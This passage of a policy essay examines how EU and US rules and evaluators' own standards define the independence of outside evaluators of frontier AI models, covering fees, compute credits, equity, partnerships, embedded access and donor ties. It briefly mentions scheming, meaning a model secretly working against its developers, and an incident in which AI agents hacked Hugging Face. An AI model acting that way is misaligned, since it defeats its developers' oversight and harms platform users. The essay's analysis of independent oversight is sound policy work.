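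The proposed 12-month ban on later jobs addresses a risk that the final regulation doesn't, which is that an evaluator with no past or present ties to a lab might still go easy on it in the hope of working there. The Commission has recognised a similar risk elsewhere in the regulation. When a lab faces a fine, its outside lawyers and technical experts can inspect confidential evidence in the Commission's file. They can't be the lab's employees at the time, and they must tell the Commission if they take a job with the lab or one of its competitors within three years of the end of the investigation. That rule exists to protect secrets and only requires people to report the job, but Article 3 doesn't require even that much of the Commission's own evaluators.

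Article 3 also lets a lab submit reasons why an expert appointed to test its model isn't independent, but the regulation gives no equivalent right to the lab's competitors, civil society groups or other evaluators. The lab has the least reason to complain about a friendly evaluator, so it will probably object to experts with ties to its rivals and stay quiet about those with ties to itself. The Commission can remove an expert based on a lab's objection only if the reasons given "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria. This high standard makes it harder for labs to get rid of demanding evaluators. The Commission may also act without an objection if a change of circumstances puts an expert's independence in serious doubt.

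### Evaluators that labs hire

Most outside evaluations in Europe will probably come from evaluators that labs hire themselves. Labs can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the safety part of the code, a lab should have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model that could pose systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it has searched properly and can't find anyone suitable.

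This second exception makes it risky to define independence too strictly. If hardly any evaluators meet the definition, a lab can search, find none and rely on its own tests, although it is then supposed to allow for the extra uncertainty. A strict definition could therefore reduce outside testing instead of improving it.

The AI Office is working on a definition of independence. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to discuss what standards evaluators should meet when labs hire them. The discussion would not cover the scientific panel or experts appointed by the Commission. The office selected 20 organisations for an online workshop on 15 July 2026, and experts from 19 of them took part. It chose the organisations partly for their experience of evaluating models, so some were presumably commenting on criteria the office would later use to assess them.

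At the workshop, the AI Office proposed scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence. In October, it published a report on the discussion. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which accompanies that report, says evaluators should be "free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence". Participants generally liked the proposal but raised some concerns and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The office presented the report as its current view, which it may revise.

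A lab that chooses and pays its evaluator always has some financial influence, so taken literally the phrase would exclude every evaluator that a lab pays. A score avoids this by measuring how much influence the lab has. For example, it could distinguish between an evaluator that gets 5% of its income from a lab and one that gets 60%. But if the office adds the points for skill and independence together, an excellent evaluator that depends heavily on one lab could still do well overall. A minimum score for each would prevent this. The European Commission has not announced that low scores will disqualify evaluators, so for now the plan is closer to discounting than to a funding ban.

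The office has since turned to embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, announces a workshop for January 2027. One question for the workshop is whether a public body such as the AI Office should grade these evaluators and place them in public tiers. The workshop may also discuss cooling-off periods between jobs and the rotation of individual evaluators. These are still only questions, but they concern evaluators' closeness to a lab's staff, which a funding rule would not cover.

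### State laws in the US

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American think tank AEI, says they deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, makes large labs explain how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. Illinois requires an annual independent audit. California may tighten its rules. In November it unveiled proposals that include independent monitors for labs, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026).

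A law that only requires disclosure has little need to define independence. The definition matters much more when a lab must obtain an outside evaluation, because the lab could otherwise comply by hiring a company it partly owns.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress hasn't passed any of the main federal bills. Of these, the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed public wording on independence. It was introduced in July 2026 with sponsors from both parties, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Lori Trahan, one of its original Democratic sponsors, released a revised version in November. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the July bill, has not formally joined the revised version.

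The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two tests of independence. The milder one applies to large labs, defined mainly as those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. They would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. A lab couldn't hire an auditor if either one "has a financial interest in the other". It could pay the auditor, as long as neither the payment nor its size depended on the findings.

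This clause bars financial interests outright, however skilled the auditor is. It applies in both directions, so a lab couldn't hire an evaluator it had invested in or one that owned shares in the lab. But the July bill's definitions don't include "financial interest". The term clearly covers shares and probably covers loans, while the bill expressly permits fees. It is much less clear whether compute credits or a research grant would count. It is also unclear whether the clause covers large joint projects, such as the one between Anthropic and Accenture, because spending money on a shared project isn't obviously a financial interest in the other company.

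The bill is more lenient toward an auditor's staff than toward the auditor itself. The audit report would have to list the people who worked on it, their conflicts of interest and the auditor's procedures for managing those conflicts. If a staff member owned shares in the lab, the auditor would have to disclose and manage that conflict, but the bill doesn't expressly bar the person from the audit. US rules for financial auditors, by contrast, prohibit people who work on an audit from owning any of the client's shares.

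The second test applies only to labs that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development and had revenue above $5 billion over three years. They would need continuing assessments from an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Commerce Department. Before granting a licence, the department would have to find that the applicant "has demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". It would have to revoke the licence if a material change later compromised that independence.

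This requirement is broader than the audit clause because it covers the whole industry, so a tie to any lab could matter. It also conflicts with the bill's own process, in which a lab chooses and hires the organisation that assesses it, and so would normally pay it. Only a handful of labs are large enough to need these assessments, and an organisation that assessed two or three of them might get nearly all its income from the AI industry. "Independence" therefore can't mean taking no industry money unless someone else pays for the assessments.

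The U.S. House text leaves this problem to the Commerce Department, which would have 180 days to write rules. The rules would have to require licensed organisations to report their revenue and funding sources and to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. The department would also define conflicts of interest, and a senior official at each organisation would have to certify in every report that the organisation had none. The department could be strict enough to refuse licences to evaluators that take compute credits or whose donors work at labs, or lenient enough to accept anyone who owned no shares. Either way, it would have a firmer legal basis than the EPA had for its ban on grant holders, because Congress would have told it to set independence standards.

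Two smaller provisions would make the independence test harder to avoid. A subcontractor would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the licensed organisation for its part of the work, so the organisation couldn't pass the testing to a subcontractor with ties to the lab. The organisation would also send each assessment to the regulator and the lab at the same time, at least once every six months. This would prevent a lab from suppressing a bad assessment before the regulator sees it, which may matter as much as who paid for the assessment. The annual audit lacks this protection because the report goes to the lab first.

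### Other federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two other proposals. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act both rely on independent verification organisations. Under the MONITOR Act, a lab would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so an evaluator's leniency could directly affect whether the model reached the public. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, an aim that officials could not apply as a test.

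The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside labs to test models before the labs used or released them. If these evaluators were federal employees, existing ethics law would cover many of their ties to the labs. Federal employees generally can't work on a matter that affects their own financial interests or those of a spouse or minor child. They also normally avoid matters involving a company that employed them in the past year, unless their agency allows it.

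Government evaluators wouldn't depend on labs for their pay, which avoids the hardest problem in the FRONTIER Act. But some of the ethics rules for government employees don't apply to contractors, and government testers already need a lot of outside help. If contractors took over the work, the SAFE AI Act would need its own definition of independence. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which would leave some time to write that definition.

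The White House is moving faster. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Developers that have to choose an auditor within weeks will tend to pick organisations they already know and have security arrangements with, and these often have existing ties to the developers.

Anthropic has been circulating a draft bill that would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess labs and their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Labs could pay evaluators if the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

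The FRONTIER Act has the same condition on payment, and OpenAI already follows it. This may be the easiest condition to agree on because labs give up very little by accepting it. Moore and colleagues' experiments with flat-fee agents suggest that it is also a weak safeguard. The 72-hour duty to report would probably be a stronger one, because an evaluator that found a serious danger would break the law by keeping quiet to please a client.

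### What evaluators ask of themselves

Evaluators have also written voluntary standards. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Transluce, METR and SecureBio were early adopters. In the forum's September 2026 open letter on embedded evaluators, the signatories cite AEF-1 as one example of conditions they want to see increasingly "standardized, codified, and enforced".

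The letter would limit ownership, other business and payment for results. It would also require evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce potential conflicts of interest. It doesn't mention compute credits, grants or donations from lab employees, so an evaluator could accept all of these and still meet the conditions if it disclosed them and took some steps to limit their influence. The ban on other business covers only "significant" commercial business, and the letter doesn't give a threshold.

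In the letter, the AI Evaluator Forum makes stricter demands about what happens after a lab has hired an evaluator. It wants labs to embed several organisations with different expertise, and to let them report disagreements with each other or with the lab's staff. It also wants evaluators to be able to speak directly to the lab's board and publish their findings and evidence, with only limited and temporary redactions. Having several evaluators would make it harder for a lab to rely on the most lenient one, unless they were all lenient in the same way.

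The signatories also want protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding arrangements that give evaluators confidence that they will "remain funded" after an unflattering report. The AI laws and bills mostly don't address future funding. A funding ban depends on whether an evaluator has taken a lab's money, but an evaluator with a guaranteed five-year contract may have less reason to please the lab than one that has never been paid and hopes to be. The letter doesn't specify who would guarantee the funding.

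The signatories, who signed in a personal capacity, include the heads of several organisations that evaluate AI. They know the work well, but they also have an interest in rules that their own organisations can meet, so they were unlikely to ask for a ban on all lab funding. Their conditions are better evidence of what working evaluators consider achievable than of how much independence is enough. A lab that disliked AEF-1 could also hire an evaluator that didn't use it, unless a regulator made the standard a condition for accepting the work.

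### Could a regulator still read a conflicted report?

In the EU, the regulator sometimes has to consider evidence from evaluators funded by AI companies. Before the European Commission fines a lab, it must give the lab at least 21 days to respond and submit evidence. The evidence must be "correct, complete and not misleading", but its author doesn't have to be independent. The article that lets the Commission disregard late material has no similar exception for material from an evaluator that the lab paid, though the Commission could still decide that such material proves very little. The scientific panel can also hold hearings to collect evidence from "stakeholders", who don't have to meet the independence requirements for panel members.

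The July version of the FRONTIER Act would leave similar routes open. The Commerce Department would write its rules through the normal public process, in which lab-funded evaluators could submit evidence. Anyone could also report a serious safety incident to the department in confidence, so an evaluator with a conflict of interest could send a warning without going through the lab. This protection is weak, though, because the U.S. House of Representatives text would require officials to review incident reports from labs but make it optional to review those from the public.

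The bill's audit clause comes closest to a rule against evidence from auditors with a conflict of interest. A lab that hired an auditor in which it had a financial interest would break the law and could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. The audit presumably wouldn't count as the independent one the lab needed. But the bill doesn't forbid officials from reading the report, so they could still act on anything alarming the auditor had found.

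## Which kinds of support should disqualify an evaluator?

A funding ban needs a list of disqualifying ties, each of which the regulator can check. A narrow ban would refuse evidence from evaluators that currently receive money from the lab whose model they are judging, or that own shares in it. A middle ban would also cover in-kind support such as free computing, ties to any other frontier lab, and ties that ended within the past 12 months. Some of the best-known evaluators would be allowed under the narrow ban but disqualified under the middle one.

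### Grants and fees

An evaluator that hopes for more fees or grants from a lab has a reason to please it. Grants can also steer what evaluators work on. In 2024, Anthropic offered to pay outside developers to build tests of advanced capabilities, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI*. Anyone can use such tests once they exist, but the funder decides which ones get built.

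The access and late disclosure that came with OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath were a bigger problem than the money itself. Labs want high scores on FrontierMath because it tests mathematical ability, and OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions. A lab with that access could train on the problems or use them to decide when a new model was ready to present publicly. Epoch first acknowledged the funding in a note added to the FrontierMath paper around the day OpenAI announced o3, and the funding became widely known only in January 2025. Most people who read about o3's score on the day of the announcement therefore didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the test.

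Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, admitted in January 2025 that the group had made a mistake. He said the contract had kept Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to tell the mathematicians. OpenAI had also agreed, but only verbally, not to train on the problems. On its *Funders* page, which lists its donors and clients, Epoch AI now commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

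Epoch's later conduct counts in its favour. When it tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it reported a score of about 10%, well below the roughly 25% OpenAI had announced in December. The gap doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model and probably used more computing power. But a group that mainly wanted to please its client could easily have withheld the result.

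Epoch AI did two more jobs for OpenAI in 2026, both connected with FrontierMath. If the regulator treated them as current, even a narrow ban would exclude Epoch's evidence on any OpenAI model, including evidence unrelated to mathematics. A middle ban would exclude its evidence on every lab's models. Epoch lists its jobs for labs but not their prices, and the payments may well be small compared with its donations. In October 2026 alone, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million in general support.

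A rule could allow for this by limiting the share of an evaluator's income that comes from any one lab. A payment of $200,000 is 1% of a $20 million budget and 20% of a $1 million one. But such a limit would favour large evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, very roughly, that a multi-month audit of moderate depth might cost $1 million or more, so one job could push a small group far over the limit. There are also only a handful of frontier labs, so an evaluator can't diversify much by finding more clients.

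The same proposal would make the rules stricter as the audit provides more assurance. A short assessment that relies heavily on what the company says would need only standard conflict disclosures. At the next level, auditors would also have to diversify their income and disclose their terms of engagement. The third of four levels, where auditors can see nearly everything the company does, is the first that would require the money to come from someone other than the company. This is a sensible way to limit the damage from a ban, but *Frontier AI Auditing* also says that audits at the third level are not yet feasible. Several of its many authors work for evaluators, which have an interest in being able to charge labs until then.

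A ban on organisations can also miss a lab's ties to the test itself. Suppose a university with no lab money runs FrontierMath on an OpenAI model and sends the score to a regulator. But OpenAI funded FrontierMath and may have seen the answers. Refusing every test that a lab helped fund would probably exclude many useful ones. It would be better to refuse a lab's score on a test whose answers that lab could see, unless the evaluator used problems it had kept from the lab. Under this rule, an Anthropic model's score on FrontierMath could still count.

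### Compute credits

An evaluator that refuses a lab's money still has to use the lab's models to test them. METR, for example, is funded mainly by donations from foundations, individuals and pooled funds, and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the EU's AI Office. It says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made by their employees or at their direction. But it uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering.

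METR wrote in an earlier fundraising post that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", citing free model access as an example. Labs gave it access for evaluations, and several also did so for research when METR wasn't evaluating anything for them. METR's current policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

Credits for a test and credits for general research create different incentives. Test credits give the evaluator nothing of value beyond the test results. General credits cover things the evaluator would otherwise have to buy, such as coding help, so losing them would increase its expenses.

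The value of free tokens can also differ greatly between testing and staff use. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 400 tasks and lets it try each one ten times, using 2 million tokens per attempt. At an average price of $5 per million tokens, the test costs $40,000. If the evaluator also has 40 staff who each use $3,000 worth of a lab's models every month for programming and research, that comes to $120,000 a month. "Free tokens" is too broad a category for a rule because it covers both uses.

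| Use of the credits | Value at list price | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Running the test | $40,000 | Allow without a cap, and disclose |
| Analysing the results | $60,000 | Allow if the analysis needs the lab's own model, and disclose |
| General research and programming | $1.44 million a year | Count as a tie above a cap |

The middle row exists because of METR's recent work at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for that assessment and used Anthropic's free tokens mostly to analyse data. That use falls between testing a model and general support. METR was working with confidential company data, which Anthropic presumably wouldn't have wanted fed into a rival's model. Where the data isn't confidential, an evaluator could use another company's model or pay for its own tokens.

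A cap on test credits would be a mistake, because a tester who runs out of tokens has to stop, even if more attempts would have revealed a dangerous capability. A lab could also use a strict cap as an excuse for giving evaluators too few credits. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors have enough computing power to check and repeat their tests. A rule could require the lab to agree on an amount before the test begins and to provide more if the evaluator needs it. It could also require the evaluator to report whether it ran short. The credits should expire when the project ends, so that they can't become general support.

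A cap makes more sense for general credits. If the evaluator in the example spends $10 million in cash a year, its free research tokens add about 14% to its resources. A 5% cap would let it accept $500,000 worth of tokens and make it pay for the other $940,000. Donors can sometimes cover such a bill, as Coefficient Giving did when it gave Epoch AI $600,000 for a compute budget in July 2026. An evaluator that buys tokens on the same terms as other customers has much less reason to fear losing the lab's favour.

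The regulator would need to value the credits, and could use their list price. The rule is meant to measure dependence, so the relevant figure is what the evaluator would have to pay to replace them. List prices are also public, so an official can check the arithmetic. They do overstate what the credits cost the lab, and the evaluator might have used fewer tokens if it had been paying for them.

Some kinds of support have no list price. An unreleased model isn't on sale, so the regulator would have to use the price of a similar released one. A lab might also give an evaluator faster service or a version without the usual safeguards, which ordinary customers can't buy. The regulator would mostly be guessing at the dollar value of such access. A cap fixed in dollars would also need regular revision, because the same sum buys many more tokens after a price cut.

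The case for counting test credits as a tie to a lab is weaker when the law requires the lab to provide them, because it can't then use them as a reward. But this depends on who chooses the evaluator. Under the EU's code of practice, labs choose which evaluators get free access, so they can still favour the ones they like. When the European Commission appoints the evaluator under Article 92 of the AI Act, the lab has much less control. A ban that counted test credits in either case would be absurd, because a lab that followed the access rules would disqualify its evaluators under the ban.

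METR would pass a narrow ban but fail a middle one, which counts all free computing. Under the middle ban, a regulator could not treat METR's evidence as independent if it concerned a lab that had supplied it with tokens, or that lab's rivals. That seems too strict for an evaluator that refuses both company money and donations from lab staff. Exempting test credits and capping other free computing would address dependence on labs without penalising METR for using the models it studies.

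### Equity

An evaluator that owns shares in a lab can lose money from a damaging finding even if nobody at the lab complains. Equity is also easier to check than most ties, since people usually know what they own and can sell it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed in January 2026 that lead auditors hold no equity in the company they audit. Anthropic likewise says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally.

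A rule on financial interests should cover everyone who works on the evaluation or can change its conclusions, as well as the evaluator's own investments. It shouldn't apply only to lead auditors, because other staff can also shape the result. The analyst who decides that a model has had enough attempts at a task may affect the result more than the lead auditor who signs the report, so the analyst's shares in the lab would matter even if the lead auditor had none.

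Small and indirect holdings are harder to deal with. Suppose a researcher has $200,000 in a retirement fund, of which 5% is in Alphabet, the owner of Google DeepMind. If a bad evaluation lowered Alphabet's share price by 2%, the researcher would lose $200. Someone with $1 million of Alphabet shares would lose $20,000. A ban on all holdings would disqualify both people, along with almost anyone who has a pension. Exempting diversified funds that the evaluator doesn't control would fix this without weakening the ban much.

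Epoch AI's investments in chip and AI stocks are a less clear case. Epoch argues that any gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a reasonable hedge for a research group that expects to be busier if AI booms, but it also means the group gets richer when AI companies do well. A regulator could allow shares in chipmakers but require an evaluator to sell direct holdings in any company whose models it assesses, or in that company's parent.

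The definition should also cover options, promised shares and bets that a share price will fall. Someone who has bet against a lab gains from an alarming report, so a rule that covered only people who gain when the lab does well would miss them.

### Commercial partnerships

Accenture's agreement to evaluate Anthropic's models combines several ties. Anthropic is paying for the evaluations, and Accenture was already the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc. Accenture also helps other businesses adopt AI. If its evaluators found a serious problem in Claude, the news could hurt that part of the firm even if Anthropic took it well.

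Anthropic gives fair reasons for choosing Accenture, but they don't show that a regulator should treat the firm as independent. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate models, and experience with real customers could well reveal problems that a laboratory test misses. Anthropic also says that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that evaluators don't reduce its own responsibility for safety.

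A limit on the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one lab would work badly here. Accenture has revenue of roughly $70 billion a year, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of the total. A nonprofit with a single small contract could fail a test that Accenture passed easily. The regulator would do better to measure income in the part of the firm that does the evaluations. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is leading the work, so its dependence on Anthropic matters more than that of Accenture as a whole. The regulator should also count money the firm earns from selling or installing the lab's products.

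Being a lab's customer shouldn't disqualify an evaluator. Evaluators regularly use commercial AI models, and a ban on every contract with a lab would cover even a $20 subscription. The US rule on auditor independence similarly lets an audit firm buy a client's products as an ordinary consumer. For AI, the test could be whether the evaluator gets special terms, shares revenue, or helps the lab sell its models.

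Companies that supply AI labs can also have conflicts of interest as evaluators. Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, examine companies such as Scale AI that prepare private data and also evaluate models. They warn about financial incentives, and about biases that can appear even when the evaluator acts in good faith. For example, if the same people wrote a lab's training material and the test questions, the questions might closely resemble what the lab's model was trained on, even if nobody intended it. A rule that covered only payments for evaluating models would not address this problem.

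Joint research is a milder version of the same problem. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that its new assessment at OpenAI builds on earlier joint work, which included stress-testing the company's methods for preventing scheming (a model secretly working against its developers). Apollo may now have to judge a training process that its own advice helped shape. But it also knows where to look for problems, and its earlier work with OpenAI reported problems as well as progress. Disqualifying everyone who has co-written research with a lab's staff would discard a lot of knowledge to prevent a fairly small bias. Barring people from assessing safeguards they helped design would be enough.

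### Ties to a rival

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is connected to two competing labs. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named it one of four organisations that would work inside OpenAI.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) uses Goodfire to illustrate a gap in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard. AEF-1 bars the lab under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. It only requires the evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake. Bak-Coleman also notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and that Anthropic may no longer hold its shares in the company. There is no evidence that Anthropic influenced Goodfire's work.

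It is hard to say which way Goodfire's interests would push it, because Anthropic's stake might give it a reason to be tough on OpenAI, while the hope of more work might give it a reason to be lenient. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale. If the report is right, Goodfire gave up a great deal of money to stay independent, which is better evidence than most evaluators can offer. The reported price also shows how much an evaluator might gain from a lab's goodwill.

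Goodfire's assignment may be a bigger obstacle than its shareholders. OpenAI says the assessments are mainly for its own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. To Mowshowitz, this looks a lot like contract work. It may be very useful, but a regulator shouldn't count it as an independent check on OpenAI just because another company does it.

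A narrow ban would stop Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI only if OpenAI paid it or it owned OpenAI shares, so Anthropic's stake in Goodfire wouldn't matter. A middle ban would exclude Goodfire if Anthropic still held that stake, but it would also exclude evaluators with much weaker links to a rival. An evaluator that had done one small job for Google DeepMind couldn't assess Anthropic, although it would gain almost nothing by hurting a former client's competitor. The middle ban should probably cover stakes and large or continuing contracts with rivals, with small past jobs disclosed instead.

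Bak-Coleman reports that when American heart specialists write medical guidelines, someone with ties to a maker of a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. An AI regulator could similarly let Goodfire's researchers explain what they found inside an OpenAI model but have someone else judge whether the model was safe enough.

### Privileged access

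METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none for its assessment at OpenAI, but both still have something to lose if the labs don't invite them back. An evaluator that works inside a lab can publish findings that nobody else can, which helps it attract donors and staff. Suppose another invitation would bring in $2 million of donations, and a harsh report would lower the chance of getting it from 90% to 60%. The report would then cost the evaluator $600,000 on average. Hoping to be invited back can therefore have much the same effect as a payment that depends on the evaluator's findings, but a ban on such payments wouldn't cover it.

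OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce shows how this can happen without bad intent. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access from early December 2026. OpenAI covers the computing, provides devices and workspace, approves the staff, and decides whether Transluce gets any further access it asks for. The two plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its report on the pilot while OpenAI decides how much to let it see next.

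Transluce has negotiated some useful protections. It will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also get the full report, but the public will get less because OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the most capable models Transluce tests.

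Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months under slightly different terms. According to Apollo's statement, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, though readers still won't learn what the employees said.

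Giving evaluators more access wouldn't remove their incentive to please the lab, and could strengthen it, because they would have more to lose. Critics of OpenAI's pilot have focused mostly on how little access it gave. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a separate pledge by AI companies to work with outside evaluators.

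Anthropic's terms for METR have become less restrictive. METR's review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. But if a lab can veto reviews, the public sees only those it allowed, which makes even an uncensored review harder to interpret. Under the arrangement announced in October, Anthropic can't veto reports by the six METR staff it hosts, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). These staff use equipment and office space that Anthropic supplies, which would technically count as support in kind under a middle ban.

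Gyges, a critic of the arrangement, thinks better terms can't solve the problem. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't one, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. The article appeared in September, before Anthropic announced the new terms, but giving up a veto over reports doesn't oblige Anthropic to invite METR back.

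METR's published work gives some reason to think that access hasn't silenced it. In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic on an important point in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR presumably still hoped to work with Anthropic when it published this. One unwelcome finding doesn't show whether METR softened others, but regulators should look for this kind of evidence.

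In its early years, METR tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on much weaker terms. It worked under confidentiality agreements, received compute credits from the labs, and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. METR later described this work as informal pilots or research collaborations and asked people not to call it auditing. A rule based only on whether an evaluator took money would have treated that early work and METR's recent reports alike.

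Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with the influence of future access, and that no specific question on its checklist would catch an evaluator's fear of not being invited back. The standard's general requirement to disclose potential conflicts of interest could cover an evaluator's hope of returning. Adding a specific question would help a little, but nearly all evaluators would like to return, so almost all would give the same answer. Readers would learn more from the terms that decide whether an evaluator can return.

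Banning evaluators with privileged access would exclude the people best placed to find hidden problems. A regulator would then have to rely on outsiders who could test only what the lab had released. A better rule would put conditions on the access. The regulator could disregard a favourable report if the lab had the right to veto publication or to end the evaluator's access without giving a reason. It could also require labs to agree to a minimum period of access and to send it the full report without redactions. An official could check most of these conditions by reading the contract.

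The hardest decision to regulate is whether a lab rehires an evaluator after the contract ends, because the lab may have good reasons to choose another. The law could require labs to tell the regulator whenever they end or decline to renew an evaluator's access, and explain why. If the evaluator had recently published a critical report, the regulator could ask to see the lab's internal discussion of the decision, or order the lab to restore the evaluator's access.

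## How far should a ban reach through donors, staff and time?

An evaluator can refuse lab money and own no lab shares, yet still get most of its budget from a donor who owns some. Its lead researcher may have recently left a lab, or may hope to work at one next year. A broad ban would cover indirect funding as well as direct ties, and would count any tie that ended within the past 36 months. It would exclude some evaluators with serious conflicts of interest, along with many whose ties hardly matter.

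### How lab wealth reaches evaluators

Indirect funding usually starts with someone who gets shares in a lab by investing early or by working there. They give some of their wealth to a foundation or a pooled fund, which makes grants to evaluators. Even if the donor asks for nothing in return, an evaluator that knows where its money comes from may worry that a damaging report will annoy the donor or leave them with less to give.

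Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and a non-voting observer on its board. His stake would now be worth billions of dollars, according to a New York Times article that Matrice Jacobine (2026) reposted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, transferred the stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

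The couple also co-founded Coefficient Giving, the funder that gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October. Their own foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff and works closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that their fortune supplied most of the $7 billion Coefficient has given away. Coefficient also gave $36 million to Redwood Research. OpenAI later brought in Redwood to help analyse a July 2026 incident in which AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face.

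Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* is fairly strict about staff. People who recommend grants must list relevant relatives, partners, close friends and former employers, and Coefficient's lawyers can recommend that they step aside. Staff can't trade shares in companies on a restricted list. But the public summary of the policy covers staff conflicts but not what happens when a major donor has a stake in a company that a grantee evaluates.

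Some criticism of these links is not careful enough. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. It found no evidence that his job had influenced Coefficient's grants, but said no mechanism exists to rule this out. Coefficient's recusal process is at least a partial mechanism, although Coefficient enforces it itself. The article also puts Coefficient's total giving since 2011 at about $336 million, roughly a twentieth of the real figure.

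That mistake is a reason to be cautious about the same article's claims on SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates labs' safety practices. The article names Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, as SaferAI's primary funder, and reports that an Anthropic researcher advises on the ratings. It also reports that SaferAI ranks Anthropic first but has cut the company's score three times. A regulator would need to see SaferAI's accounts before acting on any of these claims.

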